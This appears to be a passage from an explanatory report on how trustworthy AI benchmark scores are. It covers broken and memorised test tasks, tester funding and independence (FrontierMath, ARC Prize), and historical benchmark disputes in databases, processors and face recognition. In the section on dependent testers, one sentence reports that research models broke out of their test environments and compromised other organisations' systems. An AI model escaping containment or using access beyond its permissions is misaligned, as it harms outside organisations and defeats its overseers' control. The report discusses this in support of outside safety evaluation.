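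OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of the human fix or the exact task text for some tasks. OpenAI sells one of these models and competes with the makers of the others, but it published examples of this from all three.

Flawed coding tests distort rankings more than wrong multiple-choice answer keys do. A wrong key usually lowers all good models' scores by similar amounts, but a test that requires a function name the task doesn't state favors any model that has seen the original fix. Two equally capable models can then score several points apart.

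OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. A review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249.

Yet the best model had scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if it solved all 482 tasks that the engineers considered sound, it must also have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests let incomplete fixes through, but the engineers named that as the most common issue for only about 69 tasks. On the rest, the model presumably guessed or remembered what the tests required, unless the engineers were too strict. CAIS measured a six-point lead for Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.4 on this benchmark, but that lead could easily depend on how each model happened to do on the broken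 tasks.

### The case for small sets made by experts

Benchmarks with fewer than 1,000 questions can still be worth using, despite the calculations above, because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. At that rate, 1,800 contracts would cost about $7 million. Large, cheap benchmarks tend to consist of simpler questions, such as school science, that most models now answer well and that have little to do with the work customers want done.

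A small test on the buyer's actual work can be more accurate than a large test of something else. Suppose a 10,000-question exam has a tiny standard error but overstates model A's lead on the buyer's work by eight points. A trial on 100 of the buyer's own documents would typically misestimate that lead by about four points, if both models get around 80% right.

Small task sets are enough to reveal big differences. If one model solves 90% of a buyer's tasks and another solves 50%, 30 tasks will almost always be enough to tell them apart. But 30 tasks are too few to distinguish a model that solves 90% from one that solves 87%.

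Even one success on a very hard problem can be informative, however small the task set. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives AI models 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the benchmark needs no answer key, although people still have to translate the conjectures correctly. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%). But if a rival had settled none, the difference would be no evidence about which model was better (the sign test gives p = 0.5).

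Wang similarly argues that solving a famous open problem needs no statistics, but that once models succeed at some of a benchmark's tasks, the usual statistical standards apply, however hard the tasks are. Wang also points out that job interviewers learn a lot from a few questions because they pay attention to how the candidate reaches an answer, while a benchmark usually records only a pass or a fail after hours of work by an agent. A buyer with 30 tasks can read every answer and check every answer key, which is hardly possible with 5,000.

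## Independent testers: access, funding and permission to publish

A tester that doesn't sell a model can still rely on a company that does. The vendor may have paid for the questions, know the answers, supply the computing power or decide when the results come out. A tester's independence therefore depends on who wrote the tasks, who holds the answers, who runs the test, who pays and who can block publication.

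### Four testers compared

Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI, Vals AI and ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, all run tests themselves, but they differ more in where they get their tasks. ARC Prize writes its own. Vals AI creates many of its benchmarks in-house, according to its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Artificial Analysis runs its own benchmarks, such as AA-Briefcase, and other people's, such as Terminal-Bench. Epoch AI also runs both kinds, including its own FrontierMath and the externally built GPQA-Diamond.

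A tester that writes its own tasks can keep the answers secret to protect against leaks. But then outsiders can't check the answer key for errors, which are common enough to matter.

All four need a source of money or computing. ARC Prize takes donations, including free API credits, from individuals, foundations and AI companies. Its policy is to disclose these gifts and to give sponsors no say in what it tests, how it tests, or when it publishes. Board members and staff with a stake in a company, or a past or pending job there, must stay out of decisions about testing it.

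OpenRouter donated the credits for Epoch AI's study of how hosts differ. Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control, and the study reported a fault in OpenRouter's own software, which supports that claim.

Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and private benchmarking, and its customers include AI companies. Vals AI has an index that ranks search tools, and four companies that make such tools, Exa, Keenable, Parallel and Tavily, are "partners" on it. To keep the comparison fair, Vals AI tests each search tool with the same model and harness on a private test set.

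Makers also decide who gets early access to a model and for how long. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Early testing gives buyers an outside score while a launch is still news, but the maker's timetable can limit the test even if nobody interferes with it. ARC Prize ran its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 only at high effort "due to the short testing window", as its *Claude Opus 5* page (2026) explains. Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, but buyers didn't learn what it could do at max effort.

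When ARC Prize tests an unreleased model, it publishes the results no later than 30 days after the model's public release, and sponsors can't add a delay. But this rule seems to let a bad score stay private if the maker never releases the model. That is a milder form of the selective disclosure that *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised. ARC Prize tries to limit it by telling makers not to expect repeated rounds of testing while they develop a model.

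Written rules can't remove every pressure on evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, partly because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A stricter rule could fix that, and ARC Prize's rule already covers past and pending jobs. It is harder to fix Bak-Coleman's other complaint, that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

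### FrontierMath and o3

The best-known case of a tester depending on a vendor is Epoch AI, which relied on OpenAI to fund FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. It also has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

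The first versions of the FrontierMath paper, in November 2024, did not disclose OpenAI's support. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, when the previous best was 2.0%. A new version of the paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. bruce quotes the acknowledgement in *bruce's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, a post on the forum LessWrong reported that more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems still didn't know about OpenAI's role after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization had made mistakes.

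Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse.

Even without training on a test's questions, a maker that has seen them could use them to choose between versions of a model or to find out which kinds of mathematics it needs to work on. Rivals without access couldn't do the same. OpenAI said that it had not trained on the data or used it to guide the development of o3 at all.

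In January 2025 nobody outside OpenAI could check o3's score. The holdout set did not exist yet, and the project's lead mathematician said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on that set.

Epoch AI published its own result for the released o3 on 18 April 2025, as Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported. It was about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* collects the explanations that people offered:

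- OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing per question.
- OpenAI tested 180 problems from an earlier version of the benchmark, while Epoch AI tested 290 from a later one.
- The model itself had changed. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before release, said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and real-world use.

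The different problems could explain much of the gap or very little of it, depending on how hard the added ones were. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. Epoch AI's 290 problems exclude ten that it has made public. If the later set otherwise kept the original 180, o3 had already solved at least 35 of the 290 in December, even if it had solved all ten of the excluded problems. If it had failed every added problem, it would have scored about 12%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI measured in April. If the added problems were no harder than the old ones, it would have scored about 25% again, and differences in the model, the amount of computing or the harness would have to explain nearly all of the gap.

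The gap isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. Epoch AI's 290 problems included most of those OpenAI could see, so a model that had memorised solutions should have done well in April too.

The way to look for leaks is to compare a model's score on the holdout set with its score on the other problems. At o3's level this test is weak. A model that solves 10% of problems would be expected to get 5 of the 50 holdout problems right and 24 of another 240. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is

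√(0.1 × 0.9/50 + 0.1 × 0.9/240) ≈ 4.7 points

so a difference of less than about 9 points could easily be luck. Even if leaked answers had doubled the score on the other problems from 5% to 10%, the holdout set probably wouldn't have revealed it.

Epoch AI has since created the holdout set and published a fuller account of OpenAI's rights. Its results page now states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Readers can also inspect complete records of how models answered the public problems. Our World in Data republishes the scores in *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), with the disclosure next to the chart.

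Even so, the questions aren't independent of OpenAI, which still owns them. If an OpenAI model scores narrowly ahead of Google's on FrontierMath, readers have a reason to doubt the result that wouldn't apply to a benchmark neither company had seen.

### Secret questions and retained prompts

Even a tester that owns its questions reveals them to the vendor, because each one goes to the vendor's servers as a prompt. ARC Prize calls the tasks it sends to vendors this way its "Semi-Private" set and admits that they may leak a little over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also tracks the gap between scores on its semi-private and public tasks, since a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private ones have leaked.

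ARC Prize's other main defence is to require every vendor it tests to agree by contract to zero data retention, meaning the vendor doesn't keep the prompts or the answers.

Under its terms for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, so testers can't keep their questions from the company. It does this because some kinds of misuse are visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the policy also applies when Amazon, Google or Microsoft hosts the model, so switching hosts doesn't avoid it. In June 2026 ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would publish results if it could run the tests without handing over the questions.

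Anthropic and ARC Prize both had good reasons. Keeping a prompt for 30 days isn't the same as training on it, and Anthropic could fairly say that ARC Prize was guarding against something Anthropic had no plans to do. But ARC Prize can't take back a leaked question, and an exception for one vendor would have been unfair to those that had agreed to delete everything. As a result, readers had no verified ARC-AGI score at launch for the model that led Artificial Analysis's index.

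ARC Prize and Anthropic seem to have found a way around the problem. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and includes Fable 5.2 on all three versions. Anthropic has since offered eligible customers zero retention for a limited time, though only for "their own internal business applications", which doesn't obviously include a public benchmark. It is also introducing an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. ARC Prize may have used one of these options or negotiated its own terms.

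A technical solution would be to run the test where neither the tester nor the vendor can see the other's secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting testers as well as vendors, because results from testers who lack privacy are hard to trust. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a trial of this approach at Google DeepMind.

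The trial used secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Google put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite into the enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, put in unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute later put in its own. OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the trial, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the testers never saw the weights and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or responses.

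This would have protected ARC Prize's questions, but it wouldn't have addressed Anthropic's concern, because a vendor that can't see prompts can't search them for misuse. Flash-Lite is also a small model. In addition, a test on a sealed copy doesn't necessarily measure the service that customers buy, which includes filters and fallbacks.

### Permission to publish

Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent. Lawyers and database specialists call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1983 DeWitt and two colleagues published tests of several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, reportedly tried to get DeWitt fired. Oracle then added a ban on publishing benchmarks to its licence, and other database companies copied it.

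Such a clause can mislead buyers without anyone publishing a false number. Suppose many testers measure a product whose true score is 80%, with a standard error of 3 points, and the vendor permits publication only when the result is above 80%. The average published score will then be

80 + 0.8 × 3 = 82.4%

Every tester was honest, but the published record is too favourable.

Cloud companies have tended to replace outright bans on publishing benchmarks with conditions. As of 2025, Amazon's terms for its cloud services let customers publish benchmarks if they disclosed everything needed to repeat them and allowed Amazon to benchmark their products in return. The disclosure requirement helps readers check the results. The requirement to let Amazon run its own benchmarks mostly affects competitors, which can't publish a test of Amazon's services while their licences forbid Amazon to benchmark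 their products.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 had a different restriction, which barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. It mainly targets rivals that train on a model's answers, which is different from measuring them. In practice, model makers test each other's models openly, as Cursor did with GPT-5.5 and OpenAI did with Claude and Gemini.

An AI vendor needs a DeWitt clause less than Oracle did, because a database customer has a copy of the software to test, while an API customer has only an account that the vendor can cut off. *Safeguarding third-party AI research*, a Stanford HAI review of seven AI companies' policies, points out that companies can restrict accounts and block certain requests. The review focuses on research into safety flaws, which can look like misuse. Someone who sends a model 198 science questions is unlikely to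 lose an account over it, though biology questions may well set off a filter.

### Whether dependent testers get it wrong

In September 2026, after several AI companies had promised outside evaluators more access, the US think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. The title's warning also applies to benchmark scores. A tester with early access can still use an unsuitable harness, too few questions or a wrong answer key, and readers can't tell whether this happened from a launch post's mention of "independent testing".

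Testers with ties to vendors do publish results that those vendors dislike. Epoch AI built a benchmark with OpenAI's funding, then published a score for o3 that was less than half the one OpenAI had announced. It later reported errors in many of the benchmark's problems, which reflected worse on Epoch AI than on OpenAI.

ARC Prize, which accepts donations from AI companies, and OpenAI disagreed in the summer of 2026 over GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI reran the test with its own software, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and announced a higher score than Opus 5's 30.2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its result by arguing that a standard set-up without vendor-specific settings keeps comparisons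 fair.

OpenAI's complaint was reasonable, since MiniMax had already shown how much worse a model can perform when its earlier reasoning isn't passed back to it. ARC Prize's policy now allows two kinds of ARC-AGI-3 result, which it reports separately. One comes from a standard harness in which a model can carry forward its own notes, and the other uses the vendor's context-management features. This looks like a sensible response to the complaint, and a tester with no contact with vendors might have taken longer to make the change.

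These examples can't show how often dependence does harm, because outsiders can't count the awkward results that testers quietly drop. They do suggest that the risk is lower once a model is on sale, because anyone with an account and a few hundred dollars can then repeat many of the tests, and a tester that adjusts a score in a vendor's favour risks being caught. Outsiders can't repeat tests that use an unreleased model or a private set of questions. Holz makes a similar point about safety in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, outsiders had no way to discover or verify this for themselves.

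### What the promised audits cover

Companies promised access in 2026 mainly to deal with such incidents. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking all leading AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. The evaluators would assess risks from the models, serious incidents, and the companies' training, deployment and safeguard practices. They would have full editorial control, their pay would not depend on their findings, and they would have no other significant business with the company. A benchmarking firm with AI makers among its customers might not meet that last condition.

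Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why a safety evaluator would want this much access. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but a dangerous model could do damage inside the company long before that. Apollo Research hopes to do such work itself, so it has a stake in the argument. A buyer, however, wants tests of the final version as the public API serves it.

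On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

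These plans cover safety risks and how the companies manage them. They don't commit anyone to check the accuracy scores in a launch post, the number of attempts behind them or the cost of a typical task. An auditor with employee-level access could answer questions that Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI can't, such as whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data or how many results the company left out. But the audit would have to include those questions, and the company would have to let the auditor publish the answers.

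## Earlier disputes over databases, processors and face recognition

Disputes over vendors' scores are much older than AI APIs. Database and processor makers settled some of theirs by writing rules together. Two disputes over Amazon's face recognition service, which customers also use through an API, ended without an agreed test.

### Databases and the debit-credit test

In the 1980s, banks and shops were connecting cash machines and clerks' terminals directly to central databases, and vendors competed over how many transactions per second their systems could handle. Many quoted results on TP1, a test from IBM. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) reports that TP1 inflated results by leaving out the network and users' pauses. It was also loosely defined, and nobody supervised the vendors who ran it.

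On 1 April 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published a stricter test called DebitCredit. Each transaction imitates a deposit or withdrawal at a bank. The system reads a message from a teller's terminal, updates the customer's account, logs the change, updates the teller and branch records, and replies.

Gray anticipated several tricks. A vendor claiming 100 transactions per second needed a database of 10 million accounts, and one claiming 1,000 needed 100 million, so nobody could shrink the database until it fitted in memory. The system had to finish 95% of transactions in under a second, and vendors had to publish its total cost over five years. DeWitt and Levine reproduce the first results in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*. Gray obtained them by promising not to name the products. A system nicknamed "Lean and Mean" handled 400 transactions per second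 at a cost of $40,000 per transaction per second, while "Funny" handled one, at a cost of $400,000.

But Gray had no way to enforce the rules. Vendors kept quoting DebitCredit results while leaving out requirements that slowed their systems down. In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its first benchmark, TPC-A, turned DebitCredit into a fixed specification in November 1989. Anyone who published a result also had to publish a full disclosure report with the test data.

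Rivals complained about these reports, and at first the TPC had no procedure for handling complaints. In 1990 and 1991 it assigned a technical board to investigate challenges. The full council votes on the board's recommendation and removes a result if it finds a serious violation.

The biggest challenge came from outside the TPC in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database purely to inflate its TPC-A results. Standish said a typical customer wouldn't use the option. Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, which didn't forbid such options. Shanley, a TPC officer, concedes that Oracle had a point.

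The TPC never ruled on whether Oracle had cheated, but it banned "benchmark specials", meaning products or prices whose main purpose is to improve a benchmark result without helping real customers. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and withdrew all its results by October 1994. The TPC also made audits compulsory. Since then, a certified auditor has had to approve each result before the vendor publishes it, because removing a false result later doesn't undo the effect of advertising it.

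The rules made results more comparable, but they didn't stop vendors from tuning for the test. The best TPC-A result rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, and Shanley says the increase was too large to reflect real improvement alone. Part of it came from vendors learning from one another how to run the benchmark. DeWitt and Levine add that customers essentially never managed to reproduce vendors' results, and that competing on TPC-A led most vendors to neglect the complex queries it didn't measure.

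Vendors could also keep bad results to themselves. Shanley admitted this to Computer Business Review in the mid-1990s and said nobody had found a way to make vendors publish them. A single publishable result could then cost more than $1 million, so smaller companies struggled to take part.

### Cheap terminals and cloud prices

The TPC's price measure divides the price of the whole system by its speed:

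price per transaction per second = total price / transactions per second

This stopped vendors from quoting the price of only part of a system, but it rewarded them for saving money on parts that buyers cared little about. TPC-A required ten terminals for each transaction per second and included their cost in the total. Cutting $100 from the price of each terminal therefore lowered the price per transaction per second by $1,000, without any change to the database. The fastest TPC-A system cost $4,873 per transaction per second, so the saving would have been about a fifth.

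According to Computer Business Review, some vendors produced one-off terminals at extremely low cost. "It became a game to produce the lowest cost terminal," Shanley told the magazine. Raab writes instead, in *TPC-C*, a chapter on the benchmark that succeeded TPC-A, that every vendor priced the same model, the cheapest on the market. Even that terminal made up a large part of the reported price. In February 1995 the TPC excluded terminals from the price in TPC-C.

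Renting computers through the cloud raised new questions about price, and the TPC added rules for it in 2015. Its specification calls rented computing "Licensed Compute Services". To compare it with hardware that a customer buys, TPC (2023) can scale the cost of a short period up to three years:

three-year price = (26,280 / hours in the pricing period) × cost for that period

If a four-hour period costs $500, the price for three years (26,280 hours) is about $3.3 million. The rules also allow a pay-as-you-go method, but they prohibit comparisons between prices calculated by different methods.

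The TPC requires published prices to be available to any customer and forbids individually negotiated discounts, limited-time offers and discounts that depend on past or future purchases. A price can also be a benchmark special, for example if it takes advantage of the test not needing something that real customers need. The TPC invites buyers to use the published prices in negotiations and to report vendors that won't honour them.

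### Intel's compiler and one program in ten

SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is a nonprofit whose members include most large makers of processors and servers. Its CPU benchmarks time real programs, such as a chess engine and a video encoder. SPEC supplies the source code, and the tester chooses a compiler to turn it into instructions for the processor. For a set of ten programs, the overall score is a geometric mean:

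score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀)^(1/10)

Each r compares the tested system's performance on one program with that of a reference machine.

In February 2024 the hardware site ServeTheHome reported in *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* that SPEC had added a note to a large number of results for Intel processors. In the note, SPEC said it had ruled that Intel's compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program, which transforms XML documents. Because the change had "narrow applicability", SPEC would publish no more results that used it.

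The count later passed 2,600. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* describes the results as invalidated, but SPEC doesn't call them non-compliant in its own note and keeps them in its database "for historical reference". Intel told TechRadar that it respected the decision.

TechRadar cites an estimate by the site Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall score by 9% when a system runs one copy of each program, and by about 4% when it runs many copies at once. The overall score is the geometric mean of ten programs' results, so speeding up one program by a factor g multiplies the score by only g^(1/10). A 4% gain would therefore require the XML program to run about 1.5 times as fast (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48), and a 9% gain would require about 2.4 times.

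One of the affected results is for a server that its maker, xFusion, tested in June 2023. The ten programs' ratios in SPEC (2023) give an overall score of 385. If the optimisation added 4%, the server would have scored about 370 without it. xFusion ran the test, but Intel wrote the compiler, so a tester can follow the instructions honestly and still publish an inflated score.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* gives a rough check of the optimisation's effect by comparing a server using the older compiler with one that has a faster processor, similar cores and a newer compiler without the optimisation. The newer server is faster on nine of the ten programs but noticeably slower on the XML program. Intel had removed the optimisation before SPEC added its notes, so the ruling mostly corrected old results.

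### General and test-specific optimisation

Compilers are meant to make programs faster, and engineers test their ideas on well-known benchmarks. SPEC (2020) required optimisations used for CPU 2017 to improve performance for a larger class of programs than the benchmarks themselves, but acknowledged that general optimisations were sometimes hard to distinguish from benchmark-specific ones.

In May 2026, SPEC (2026) released CPU 2026, whose rules define benchmark specials in more detail. An optimisation counts as one if it recognises a SPEC program, for instance by its name, or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. The rules don't mention Intel, but the second condition closely resembles the note on Intel's results.

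A vendor can defend an optimisation by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real program by more than 1.75%. The vendor runs the program ten times with the optimisation and ten times without, and compares the medians. This threshold is low enough that an optimisation that made a SPEC program 50% faster and an outside program 2% faster would meet it. But if there is proof that the optimisation relies on information from the benchmark, the committee has to weigh other evidence, such as whether the same method helps substantially different code.

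SPEC relies on rival companies, not independent auditors, to check its CPU benchmark results. Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA are among the companies on the committee that reviews them. SPEC says the main reviewer of a result should not be a vendor of technology that affected it. If a vendor publishes a score elsewhere, any SPEC member can demand the complete results file, and the vendor must provide it within ten working days.

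The other defence is to replace the test programs. In the mid-1990s SPEC's president, Kaivalya Dixit, told Computer Business Review that benchmarks had to change every two years or vendors would learn to manipulate them. SPEC's CPU 2017 benchmark lasted nearly nine years. SPEC scheduled its website to stop accepting CPU 2017 results six months after the launch of the replacement, CPU 2026.

### Face recognition at 80% and 99%

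Amazon Rekognition can compare a photo with a database of faces and return possible matches, each with a score for how similar the faces are. The customer sets a threshold, and Rekognition leaves out matches that score below it. The default was 80%.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition's default settings to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. People of colour made up about 39% of the wrongly matched members but only about 20% of Congress.

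Amazon objected that an 80% confidence threshold was suitable for tasks such as recognising objects, but far too low for police work. A spokesperson first gave 95% as the minimum for police, and a day later Matt Wood, an Amazon executive, recommended 99%. Wood also complained that the ACLU hadn't published its data or its full method. Amazon then ran its own test, comparing members of Congress against a database of more than 850,000 faces, and reported no false matches at 99%.

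The larger database made Amazon's test harder. If f is the chance that two different people's photos match and N is the number of faces in the database, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The ACLU's test falsely matched 28 of 535 members of Congress using a database of 25,000 faces, which implies a false match rate (f) of about two in a million per comparison. At the same rate, a database of 850,000 faces would produce false matches for about 450 members, or 84%. Amazon's database had different photos, so this is only a rough guide, but the threshold clearly made a very large difference.

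Amazon's result doesn't show that 99% is the right threshold for police. A higher threshold also rejects more correct matches, and neither test measured how many. Zero errors in 535 searches is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a police force that makes thousands of searches would still get false matches.

The ACLU's main reply was that Amazon had chosen 80% as the default and did nothing to stop police from using it. Evidence about actual use is thin but supports the ACLU. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then the best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo in January 2019 that it neither set nor used a threshold. The Washington Post later reported that the office's deputies got five possible matches for every search, however weak the matches were, which meant that all five were wrong if the person in the photo wasn't in the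 database.

Amazon could fairly answer that the deputies treated matches as leads and checked them. That makes a false match less dangerous, but it also means Amazon ran its 99% test on a set-up this customer didn't use. One county's practice doesn't establish what most customers did.

### The Raji and Buolamwini audit

In January 2019 the researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published *Actionable Auditing*, a study of APIs that guess a person's gender from a photo. An earlier audit by Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and found that they made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

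| Company | First audit (2017) | Second audit (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon's service made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but had an error rate of 31.4% on darker-skinned women. The photos included 271 darker-skinned women, which gives that rate a margin of about 5.5 points either way, so chance can't explain the difference.

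Wood replied for Amazon again. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*, his main objection was that guessing gender and identifying a person are separate services with different models and training data. He also said that the audit didn't state its confidence threshold, and that Amazon had launched a new version of Rekognition in November 2018, after the test. Amazon's own test of 12,000 images found no significant difference across six ethnicities in how accurately Rekognition guessed gender.

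Wood was right that errors in guessing gender don't measure how often Rekognition misidentifies people. For the same reason, Amazon's report of zero false matches in a separate face-matching test wasn't evidence about the gender errors. The new version could explain why Amazon and the auditors got different results, since both could be correct for the version they tested. But Amazon's comparison by ethnicity, at least as reported, didn't give separate results for darker-skinned women, the group with the high error rate.

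Dozens of AI researchers later signed an open letter defending the audit. They argued that errors in one face-analysis product were a good reason to examine related ones, and that no law required police to use the threshold Amazon recommended.

Amazon also said that a test by NIST, the US standards agency, wouldn't settle the matter, because NIST tested a simple model in isolation, while Rekognition combined several models and processing steps that Amazon couldn't separate. It offered to help NIST improve its tests. In June 2020, during protests against police violence, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and it later extended the ban indefinitely, but this didn't resolve how the service should be tested.

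### Which remedies suit AI APIs

TPC-style disclosure would also work well for AI benchmarks. If AI vendors had to publish the harness, effort setting, number of attempts and fallback rule behind every score, many of the misunderstandings over Grok 3 and Grok 4.5 would disappear. An auditor could check those details from the test records before the vendor published its launch post.

Pricing the whole job would also work for AI APIs, but vendors would soon find a loophole like the cheap terminal. A benchmark might send the same 20,000 tokens of instructions with each of 1,000 questions, in quick succession. On Claude Opus 5.5, those instructions cost 8 cents each time at the normal input price but 0.4 cents when they come from the cache. A customer who asks one question an hour would never benefit from the cache, which expires after five minutes. The TPC's rules against prices that exploit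 an unrealistic test would help here, because testers would have to consider how often real customers send requests.

SPEC's approach to reproducing results works less well for AI APIs. SPEC expects a later tester to be able to obtain the same processor and compiler and get about the same score. But an API customer can't buy last June's service if the maker has since changed its filters or withdrawn the model, however fully the original test was disclosed. A score would therefore need a date and regular retests.

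Peer review by rivals is even harder to copy. The TPC and SPEC can show competitors everything because databases and processors don't learn the answers to a test. If AI companies reviewed one another's complete test records, the questions could end up in training data. Auditors could review the records in confidence instead, but buyers would have to trust the auditors more than they have to trust SPEC's reviewers.

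The ban on benchmark specials would work for some tricks, such as a harness that recognises a benchmark's name and changes its prompt, which an auditor with access to the code could find. The ban would be harder to apply to training, because nobody can turn off the part of a model's training that helped with one benchmark and run the test again, as Intel could with its optimisation.

The nearest substitute is to compare progress on the benchmark with progress on new tasks of the same kind:

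unexplained gain = gain on the benchmark − gain on new tasks

Suppose a new model scores 72% on a public benchmark, up from 60%, but only 61% on new tasks, up from 58%. That leaves 9 points of the benchmark gain unexplained. With 200 tasks in each set and one attempt per task, the standard error of that gap could be as high as 7 points, so it might be luck. The gap also wouldn't show whether the vendor had deliberately trained on the benchmark.

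A hidden model is less of an obstacle than Amazon's reply to NIST suggests, at least for buyers. Raji and Buolamwini tested services without seeing inside them, by sending photos through the APIs as a customer would and recording the answers. The three companies from the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points, while the two newly audited companies had high error rates. That suggests public pressure helped, although the three may also have tuned their products to the kind of photos they knew the auditors would use.

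The TPC never managed to stop vendors from hiding bad results. This problem matters less for AI models on public sale, because outsiders can run many of the tests and publish the scores unless the vendor's terms include a restriction like a DeWitt clause.
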